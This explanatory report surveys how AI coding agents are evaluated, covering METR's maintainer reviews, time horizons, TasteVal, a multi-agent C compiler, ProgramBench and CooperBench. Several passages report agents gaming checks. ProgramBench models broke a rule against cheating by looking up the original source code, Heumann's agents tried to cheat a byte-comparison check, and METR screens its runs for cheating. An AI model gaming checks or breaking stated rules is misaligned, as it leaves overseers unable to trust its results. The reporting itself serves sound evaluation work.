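METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. The most serious was a failure of *core functionality*, where the patch did not resolve the issue or had bugs. The second was breaking other code, and the third was poor *code quality* in a patch that worked, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's standards. A few rejections had no recorded reason.

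Poor style explains only part of the gap. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as saying that "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections were for problems with core functionality. Those patches are false passes even when judged only against the issue text, because the tests missed a fault in what the user had asked for.

The reasons maintainers rejected patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 barely raised the share of patches that maintainers accepted, but it replaced many test failures with working patches that fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

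### Whether the gap is growing

The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores. METR treats this as weak evidence, and its variations on the analysis, in the table below, show why. Every row except the second includes the correction for inconsistent reviewers.

| Analysis | Average gap in points (standard error) | Growth of the gap in points per year (standard error) |
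|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All five models, uncorrected | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Without GPT-5 | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

Every row shows a clear average gap, but it is not clear that the gap is growing. Without GPT-5, the only one of the five models that was not the best on the benchmark when it came out, the growth is indistinguishable from zero. In scikit-learn, the only project with two reviewers, the gap appears to have narrowed.

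Even a firm trend toward a wider gap between test scores and maintainers' decisions would not show that passing patches were getting worse. Suppose maintainers would merge half of all passing patches. If the share of a model's patches that pass the tests rises from 40% to 60%, the share that maintainers would merge rises from 20% to 30%. The gap grows from 20 points to 30, although the passing patches are no worse than before.

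The blog Entropic Thoughts used the same data to make a much bolder claim, that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. It found that a flat line predicted the merge rates slightly better than a rising one, but five models are too few to support the claim. A merge rate also counts a patch that fails the tests the same as a working patch with clumsy code, so it doesn't show the kind of progress that Opus 4 made.

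### The smaller study of 2025

METR (2025) had tried the idea on a smaller scale the previous August, with harder tasks. It took 18 issues from stdlib, a large JavaScript library, and Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The issues came from its trial of AI tools among experienced developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tools slowed those developers down by 20%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human authors' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read one attempt at each of 15 issues and judged none mergeable.

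Only four of those 15 attempts passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, two had other quality problems, and one did not work properly.

One task was to write a function that extracts part of a text without splitting characters such as emoji, which a computer may store as several units. The agent's function passed all the tests, but it was longer than the human version, checked its inputs unnecessarily, and did its own counting instead of using the library's existing function. It also lacked proper tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person could fix these problems in 15 minutes. The average for the four passing attempts was 26 minutes, while the original developers had needed 1.3 hours for a typical task in the study. METR calls these estimates very rough, but they suggest that a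 patch a maintainer would reject can still save most of the work.

The 2025 result, none of four patches accepted, is hard to compare with the later study's uncorrected rate of about 40% for passing patches because the tasks were very different. The human-written changes averaged over 500 lines in 2025 and about 17 in 2026. The 2025 reviewers were METR's staff, not maintainers, and there was no baseline of human patches to correct for their strictness. They also counted missing tests against the agent, although ignoring this would not have made any patch acceptable, since each of the 15 had at least three of the five kinds of fault. With only four patches, reviewers would have rejected all of them about one time in eight even if each had a 40% chance of acceptance.

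### Two estimates of unfair tests

In its main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this with the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%). That seems to contradict OpenAI's audit, which found faults in 59.4% of 138 tasks, and so in at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

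OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct solution, whereas METR looked for patches that the tests had rejected but a maintainer would merge. A task with faulty tests often produces no such patch. In the pylint task, for example, an agent that misses the function name the tests require might also draw the diagrams wrongly, or draw them correctly with code that a maintainer would not merge.

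OpenAI and METR also chose their samples differently. OpenAI picked tasks that had given a strong model trouble, which overrepresents faulty tasks. METR's failing patches came from a pilot and a later check and were not a random sample. Any from weaker models may simply have been wrong.

A rough calculation shows that both findings can be right. At a rate of 16%, four or five of METR's 27 issues would have faulty tests. Maintainers accepted about 40% of the patches that passed the tests. So even if the agents' code worked on all of the issues with faulty tests, maintainers would probably accept only one or two of those patches, and METR found one. One in 27 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. Brand and Denain, writing for Epoch AI before OpenAI's audit, called the benchmark's error rate relatively low.

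False fails matter most for the best models, because faulty tasks make up a growing share of the tasks those models still fail. METR recalculated its results with the same small error rate for every model and found little change, but that rate may be too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which failed about 32 of the 95 tasks. If 16 of the 95 tasks were faulty, in line with OpenAI's minimum, and Sonnet 4.5 failed them all with working code, maintainers would have merged about six more of its patches at a 40% acceptance rate. That would raise its uncorrected score by between six and seven points, compared with an average uncorrected gap of 34.9 points.

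### Newer models and real projects

METR does not claim that agents can't write mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a change after the first review. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults. It also used only one benchmark and one set-up for running the agents, and the newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. According to The Decoder, Becker thinks even a tenfold gap closes fast when capabilities double every three to six months. At that pace the 8-minute horizon would reach 50 minutes in 8 to 16 months, though the horizon based on the tests would also have grown by then.

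Nobody appears to have repeated the blinded review with models from 2026. The closest follow-up is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's experiments among the reasons for building it. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and turned their standards into lists of criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are *blockers*, which a change must meet before a maintainer would merge it. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero; otherwise, it earns a weighted score on the full list. Tests and AI models apply the criteria, so no maintainer reads the agents' patches.

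One task asks for a function called `LOG_WARNING` that will print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning, then printed the remaining lines directly to the error output. Users see the same text, but if a developer later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line will go to the file. The maintainer made this a blocker. The patch has the same kind of weakness as the online shop's cache, because both spread one decision over several places in the code.

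In June 2026 Opus 4.8 had the best score, 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. On Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October with larger tasks and more blockers, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. The same two models had scored 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version, FrontierCode 1.1. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that these are averages of weighted scores over five runs per task, so they are not merge rates and cannot extend METR's trend. But they suggest that the best models of late 2026 still often miss requirements that maintainers consider essential, at least on tasks chosen to be hard.

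FrontierCode also has a parallel to the 68% baseline. In 80% of version 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Cognition says its reviews often found subtle cases that the merged code had missed.

Merge rates from real projects cover far more pull requests, but the reviews are not blinded and there is no common set of tasks. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares pull requests that fix slow code and finds that maintainers merged 41% of those from agents and 80% of those from people. Some of that difference may come from how maintainers treat agents or from which problems people give agents. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the terminal program library SwiftTerm, estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. He says that AI fixes went from "flat-out wrong" to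 roughly right within a year.

Maintainers also make the opposite mistake and merge flawed patches. *Merged, Not Measured* timed 30 merged performance fixes and found that nine brought no significant gain or made the code slower. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from agents and found that their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human pull requests in the same projects. At the time of merging, the pull requests that would need fixing looked almost the same as the rest.

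## Tasks that take days: METR's time horizon and results from real use

Most issues in SWE-bench Verified are small, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well an agent handles work that takes several days. METR's *time horizon*, which its study of maintainers also used, compares short and long tasks by how long skilled people need to do them. By November 2026 the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days. In the same week OpenAI reported that agents finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers gave them.

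### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long.

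The parts of a long task have to depend on one another. METR would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide them up. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault.

Agents then attempt every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

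P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

In this equation, *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *b* is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are (*h*/*t*)ᵇ. When a task is as long as the horizon, the odds are 1, which means a 50% chance of success.

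Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 27 hours and a slope of 0.6. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4, so the 80% horizon is the task length *t* at which (27/*t*)^0.6 = 4. Solving for *t* gives 27 divided by 4^(1/0.6), or about 2.7 hours. The model therefore completes half of 27-hour tasks but only 80% of tasks a tenth as long. The slope is invented but realistic, since METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6 gave a horizon of about 12 hours for 50% success and a little over one hour for 80%.

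The fitting program picks the values of *h* and *b* that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Because some tasks closely resemble each other, METR gives each task in a large family less weight, so that sixteen related tasks count as much as four unrelated ones.

The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent often gets the same result each time it tries a given task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning a failed task will therefore often produce another failure.

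METR's human times also come from people who have little or no background in the project, like a new employee or a freelancer, and who work on self-contained tasks. A developer who already knows the code would usually be faster, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do what an experienced team member does in a day.

### Why long tasks are scarce

The most informative tasks are those that a model solves about half the time. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* illustrates this with Opus 4.6, which solved 94% of tasks lasting between 16 minutes and 1.1 hours. Given that result, its 98% success on the 82 tasks under four minutes added almost no information about its horizon.

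Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* suite, released in January 2026, were at least eight hours long. METR had measured human times for five of those, and the other 26 lengths were estimates. With so few long tasks, the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

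Money is one obstacle to adding long tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million, not counting task design. If nobody completes a task, METR still has to estimate how long it takes.

Longer tasks are also harder to score. METR's method needs a program that can check whether the agent succeeded, and a project of several days usually has more acceptable solutions than a small bug fix. A strict program would reject some of them, as the hidden tests in SWE-bench did. Agents may also cheat, so METR uses models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them. A full evaluation of one model typically takes at least one to two weeks.

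### The November 2026 update

METR eventually built a harder suite. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. In early 2025, the best public model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about one hour. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

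The doubling time depends on the tasks and years used to estimate it. When METR moved to its January 2026 suite, the estimate fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024, even though the two suites shared most of their tasks. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls within that range. It is evidence that progress has been faster than the original seven-month trend, but only weak evidence about whether the pace has changed within the past year.

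Forecasts show how hard it is to interpret individual time horizons. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, but the two are only roughly comparable because the November task suite was harder.

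If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow tenfold in a year, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks of that length would take 27,000 hours of work, so METR cannot keep extending the measure this way for long, even if the trend continues.

### What survives the statistical criticism

METR published some of the most useful criticism itself. In March 2026 it reviewed its statistical choices after correcting an error that had raised recent models' horizons by up to a quarter. METR fits a curve on which a strong model almost never fails a trivial task, but models sometimes do. Fitting those failures flattens the whole curve, which then reaches 50% at a longer task length. When METR recalculated as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though this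 change gave it a strictly better record. Its 80% horizon almost doubled.

Using only the private tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done so well on a group of five public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

Task lengths are also uncertain. METR found that about 80% of individual human times lie within a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of four. Because of this noise, the lengths of the longest tasks are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might reduce those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

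Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the assumption in METR's formula that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced the straight line this assumption implies with a *spline*, a flexible curve, which they fitted to the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. They required only that longer tasks could not become easier.

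The curve was almost flat between two and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI, however long they took people. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as tenfold gains. Nguyen and Fithian also fitted each method to some families of tasks and used it to predict the results on others. Their method did better than the standard curve on all 12 measures they tried.

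The flat stretch changes the estimates for models of GPT-4's generation, but the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also estimated each model's ability from its results across all tasks, and after rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. So METR's chart may be a good record of general ability on these tasks even where its labels in minutes are misleading. But the analysis used the older suite, and the researchers warn that longer tasks could also have flat or steep stretches.

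*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how errors in the human times would affect the horizons. METR uses only successful attempts, which leaves out people who gave up. Including the failed attempts makes the task times longer and raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas METR's correction for overestimated long tasks lowers them. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

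The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It is so stable because predicted success in the formula depends only on the ratio *h*/*t*, so doubling every human time would double every horizon without changing the growth rate. An error that varies with task length matters more because it can change that rate. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, it has recorded those tasks as shorter than they would be for an average professional, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

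The finding of rapid exponential growth on checkable software tasks holds despite these caveats. The 27-hour figure is much less certain and could easily be too high or too low by a factor of two.

### Tasks without a checkable answer

All of these analyses assume that a program can check whether a model succeeded. Kinniment and colleagues also set tasks that require more judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. People scored the arguments better than the models did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*.

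The same account describes the evaluation designs in two ways that are hard to reconcile. It says that METR's staff considered none of them useful, but also that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's wording is the better guide because its researchers did the scoring. By that rating, the work is only just acceptable but has improved noticeably in a year.

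These results cannot be plotted on the same chart as the 27 hours, because a researcher's opinion of an evaluation design has no obvious pass mark and different researchers may apply different standards. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Detailed rubrics, which list separate grading criteria, can make the scores more consistent, but someone still has to choose the criteria.

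The philosophy task also matters for oversight. If models are worse than people at judging arguments that have no answer key, developers have less reason to trust them to grade work whose quality is a matter of judgement, even if those models write code well.

### Tasks that researchers hand to agents

Real use supplies tasks that nobody designed for a benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, examines how the company's own researchers use coding agents. Without human intervention, agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also reports the 46% figure.

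The average combines very different results for different kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. An agent that monitors experiments well may therefore be of little help with the central code.

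In an earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This sounds more impressive than the November figure but is compatible with it, because a system can complete some tasks that take several days and still fail more than half of those that take an afternoon.

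A rough calculation gives a much shorter time horizon for real use than for the benchmark. On the curve from the worked example, with a horizon of 27 hours and a slope of 0.6, an agent would finish 79% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of tasks of about that length. With the same slope, 46% corresponds to a horizon of about 2.3 hours, roughly a twelfth of the benchmark figure. Part of the difference could come from the models, because the 27-hour figure is for the best public model, which OpenAI's researchers may not use.

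The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the gap is much wider. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares 80% horizons and finds that benchmark-based estimates for the same models are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. For the best model available on September 1, Naam's benchmark estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure, so OpenAI's figure would therefore be about 12 minutes.

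Naam inferred the benchmark figure in this comparison, 26.7 hours, from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, rather than from METR's tests. It looks too high, because METR's November measurements reached 27 hours at 50% success, and a model's 80% horizon has to be shorter than its 50% horizon. With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon would be 2.7 hours, about 13 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. With a steeper slope of 1, it would be 6.75 hours, about 34 times OpenAI's figure and close to Naam's comparison of the same models. The gap is therefore plausibly between 10 and 35 times, not 133.

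Naam also argues that horizons in real use are growing much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart, citing OpenAI's 80% horizon between June and October. The longer record is less clear. On a curve like METR's, the rise in the success rate from 23% to 46% between March and November corresponds to a horizon that doubles every three to five months, depending on whether the slope is 0.6 or 1. That is not obviously slower than METR's 3.6 months. But two success rates are too few to establish a trend, and the tasks may have changed in between. OpenAI's September report says that agents were taking on increasingly complex work, which would hold the success rate down.

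Even with perfect data, the two horizons would differ. Several features of real use pull the results apart:

- Delegated tasks often depend on earlier conversations and unwritten decisions, whereas METR writes down what its tasks require. An agent may do good work on the wrong interpretation.
- The human time means something different. METR times outsiders, but once a researcher has handed a task to an agent, somebody has to estimate how long it would have taken a person. Three hours for an experienced researcher might be a day or more for METR's contractors, which would make the real gap smaller than it looks.
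- Some delegated tasks may be impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. If a tenth of them are, an agent has to finish 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, so a few hopeless requests can shorten an 80% horizon drastically.
- A person decides whether the work is finished, and may reject work that would pass a test, as METR's maintainers did.

According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original suite, where success is easier to verify. The 46% figure is more relevant to someone deciding whether to hand a model an afternoon's research. METR's measure is better for comparing models over time, because every model is tested on the same tasks.

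### How much time AI saves a developer

A success rate does not measure how much time an agent saves, because checking a finished task may take an hour. METR's developer trials measured the total time directly. In early 2025, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the ones on which they could use AI. Tasks took 20% longer when developers could use AI, although the developers believed afterwards that it had made them faster.

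That result comes from the tools of early 2025, used mostly by people who already knew the code extremely well, so it is not evidence about current agents. METR began a second trial later that year, and Becker, Rush and colleagues reported on it in February 2026. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

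The researchers distrusted even these estimates because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks for this reason. AI would probably have helped a great deal with those tasks, so the trial likely underestimated its benefit. One remedy is to set the tasks in advance so that developers cannot hold any back. METR piloted this design in November 2026.

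A speed-up of this kind cannot be converted into a time horizon. An agent that fails every eight-hour task could still save a developer hours by writing the routine parts, and an agent with a long horizon might save little time if its user has to read all its output line by line.

### Turning research judgement into a number

Two researchers with equally good programmers may get very different results because one chooses better experiments. Neither time horizons nor time savings measure this skill separately. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures it by how much computing time a researcher needs to reach a given result.

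TasteVal splits the work between two agents. The *Researcher*, the model under test, describes experiments and interprets the results but never writes the code. The *Coder*, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the experiments on a single H100, a powerful AI chip, and sends back a report. The Researcher then plans the next experiment. Each run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total. Two other models monitor the messages in both directions to keep each agent in its role.

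The benchmark has eight tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each task is scored on a continuous scale rather than as pass or fail. The Researcher sees its score on one set of data while it works, but its final score comes from a test set it never sees. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks private to avoid contamination.

For comparison, they recruited 24 people with relevant research experience and gave them the same Coder and the same budgets. At least two people attempted each task after being paid to read about the subject, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. The recruits could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

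The main measure is the *compute multiplier*, the expert's chip time divided by the model's chip time at the same score. Since two runs rarely end with equal scores, Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the weaker run's final score. Suppose both runs last 40 hours. If the model reached the expert's final score after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the expert passed the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. They take the geometric mean of the multipliers over six runs per task, and then over the tasks. Older models are too weak to compare directly with the experts, so they compare these with other models and chain the ratios together.

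Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. On average, its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. Claude Fable 5.1 scored about 1.7, but its interval included 1, so it may be no better than the experts. Both models refused one of the eight tasks, and excluding that task for everyone hardly changed their results.

The trend depends heavily on the choice of measure. The best models' compute multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. Their final scores relative to the expert's, ignoring chip time, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The difference may arise because experts make most of their progress early and then improve slowly. A model that does slightly better can then reach the expert's final score many hours sooner, which greatly increases its multiplier.

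TasteVal covers only part of what researchers mean by taste. The model receives a problem that someone else considered worth solving, and its experiments produce a score within hours. Choosing the problem is harder to test, since it may take years to find out whether the choice was good. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that their tasks are deliberately easy to verify and give quick feedback. The multiplier also applies to experiments run one after another on one chip, so a value of 2 means finishing in half the time on the same hardware rather than needing half as many chips.

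## Many agents on one codebase: coordination and architecture

A time horizon describes what one agent can finish, but developers now also set many agents to work on the same program. An evaluation could then score the finished product, each agent's contribution, or how hard the design would be to change later. In early 2026 a team of Claude agents wrote a working compiler. Its tests measured the product well but revealed little about which agent had contributed what or how easily anyone could extend the code.

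### Sixteen agents write a compiler

A *compiler* translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one for the programming language C. Carlini asked for a compiler that could build the Linux operating system and specified only some aspects of the design. The agents wrote it in the language Rust, without internet access.

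No agent was in charge, and the agents could not send each other messages. Each worked on its own copy of the code and coordinated with the others through git, a tool that records and combines changes:

1. The agent picked a task, usually the most obvious next problem, and claimed it by adding a text file with a name such as `parse_if_statement.txt` to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git blocked the second claim and that agent had to pick another.
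2. When it had finished the work, it fetched the other agents' latest changes and merged them with its own. The changes often conflicted, and the agent had to reconcile them.
3. It uploaded the result and deleted the text file. A new session then started with no memory of the previous one, so agents left notes on their progress and on approaches that had failed.

Carlini also gave some agents standing jobs. One merged duplicate code, another wrote documentation, and a third criticised the design as a Rust developer would and restructured the code.

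Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests, because agents with a faulty grader would solve the wrong problem. He collected existing test suites for compilers, wrote scripts to build open-source programs, and added tests when he noticed new kinds of mistakes. While many tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Once 99% passed, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program.

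This division of work stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, because compiling it was one huge task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini solved the problem with GCC, an established C compiler he could trust. A script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its share of the files correctly. If not, the script switched some of those files to GCC to narrow the search. The agents could then fix different bugs in different files. Some bugs appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, so finding them took a further search for such pairs.

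The project took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 in model use, not counting the value of Carlini's time. It produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build Linux for three processor families and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

The agents' compiler still depends on GCC in places. On x86 processors, Linux starts up in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for this stage must fit in 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced over 60 kilobytes of code, so it uses GCC for that stage, which Carlini calls cheating. A test that checked only whether Linux starts would not reveal this. The compiler's output is also less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off.

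Carlini considered the Rust code reasonable, but nowhere near what an expert would write. New features and fixes often broke existing ones, and he could not remove several of the limitations despite trying hard. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a more favorable opinion from Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools. Lattner called the compiler a "competent textbook implementation" and compared it to the work of a strong undergraduate team. Both are expert opinions of the design, whereas the 99% measures only the compiler's behavior.

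### Existing programs as an answer key

GCC was useful because it already did what the new compiler was supposed to do. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built on such reference programs. It uses 200 open-source programs, from small command-line tools to the video converter FFmpeg, with the source code removed. An agent receives the user documentation and the finished program, which it can run but not inspect. It has to write a program that behaves the same way, in any language and with any design. Another agent created the hidden tests by running the original programs on many inputs and recording what they did.

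A reference program prevents many of the false fails that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, because an agent that is unsure what should happen can run the reference program to find out. False passes remain possible, since no test suite covers every input. In May 2026, none of nine models passed all the tests for any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. The models tended to put a whole program into a single file with long functions, which didn't lower their scores because the tests check only behaviour.

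The agents normally have no internet access. When Yang and colleagues allowed access in a separate experiment but forbade cheating, AI judges flagged cheating in 20% to 36% of the tasks attempted by the three stronger models, mostly because the model had looked up the original source code. The judges often disagreed, so these rates are uncertain.

Hobbyists who rebuild commercial video games use a stricter comparison. *Decompilation* means reconstructing a program's source code from the finished program. In a *matching* decompilation, the new source code has to produce exactly the same bytes as the original program when built with the original compiler and settings. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that an agent can repeat this check for hours without a person grading its work.

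Such projects used to take volunteer teams years. On October 15, 2026, decomp.dev, a website for these projects, announced that it was closing. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, quotes its administrator saying that AI had "broken" the community side of the work. But in many of the recent successes, according to TechSpot, the agents finished projects that volunteers had already worked on for five or six years.

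Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, shows what happens without such a check. He and several collaborators spent three months using agents to rebuild a shooting game, which Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* from 2009. In the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. They rebuilt about 80% of the game, and it started, showed its menu and loaded maps. The code was very readable but often wrong. The agents had invented some logic, dropped other logic that seemed unnecessary, and replaced simple memory reads with much slower lookups.

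The reviewing agent caught some bugs but rarely questioned design decisions. When the other agents' comments justified a departure from the original, it also accepted the justification without checking. Heumann blames the lack of a definition of "correct". The plan included modernising the game, so a difference from the original could be a mistake or an improvement. He postponed the modernisation and added an automatic comparison with the original. Tom's Hardware reports that the agents first tried to cheat this check, but that the rebuilt game now contains 99% of the original's functions, 83% of which match byte for byte. The other functions may still be correct, because two pieces of code can behave identically and compile to different bytes.

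Even a perfect byte-for-byte match doesn't show that the source code is good, because tangled code can compile to the same bytes as clean code. In *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, Lewis wants the code to look like something a developer of the period could plausibly have written, partly because later functions can then share its structures.

A new system has no reference program. If the online shop designs its own loyalty scheme, for example, no existing program shows what should happen to a customer's points when they return half an order. Somebody has to decide, and then put the decision into tests, a rubric or a specification precise enough for a proof. Two good teams might decide differently, and may not notice the question until part of the scheme is running.

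### Features that have to fit together

The compiler agents shared one goal, but developers on an ordinary project often work on separate features that affect the same code. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do this. It contains 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. In each task, two agents each implement one feature. They work on separate copies of the code and can message each other at any time, but neither sees the other's feature description or code.

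When both agents have finished, a program merges their patches. A small AI model resolves trivial conflicts, such as different indentation. Both features' tests then run on the merged code, and the pair succeeds only if every test passes. To show that the features are compatible, the researchers wrote joint solutions that pass every test. For comparison, a single agent also implements both features.

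Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on only 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent doing the work of both. Across all five models, pairs did 30% worse than single agents on average. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is unavoidable if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If features succeeded independently, a rate of 68.6% for two agents would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual rates were about 10 and 17 points lower, which suggests that coordination also became harder.

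Messages took up as much as a fifth of the agents' steps. The messages reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly raise the success rate. Khatua and colleagues explain that agents used them to agree on who would edit which lines, but not always on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines but never discussed the values their code should use, so the merged program failed.

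The researchers read 50 failed attempts and sorted them by cause:

- *Expectation* (42%): an agent ignored work that its partner had clearly announced. One agent heard exactly where its partner would insert some code, then carried on as if that code would not exist.
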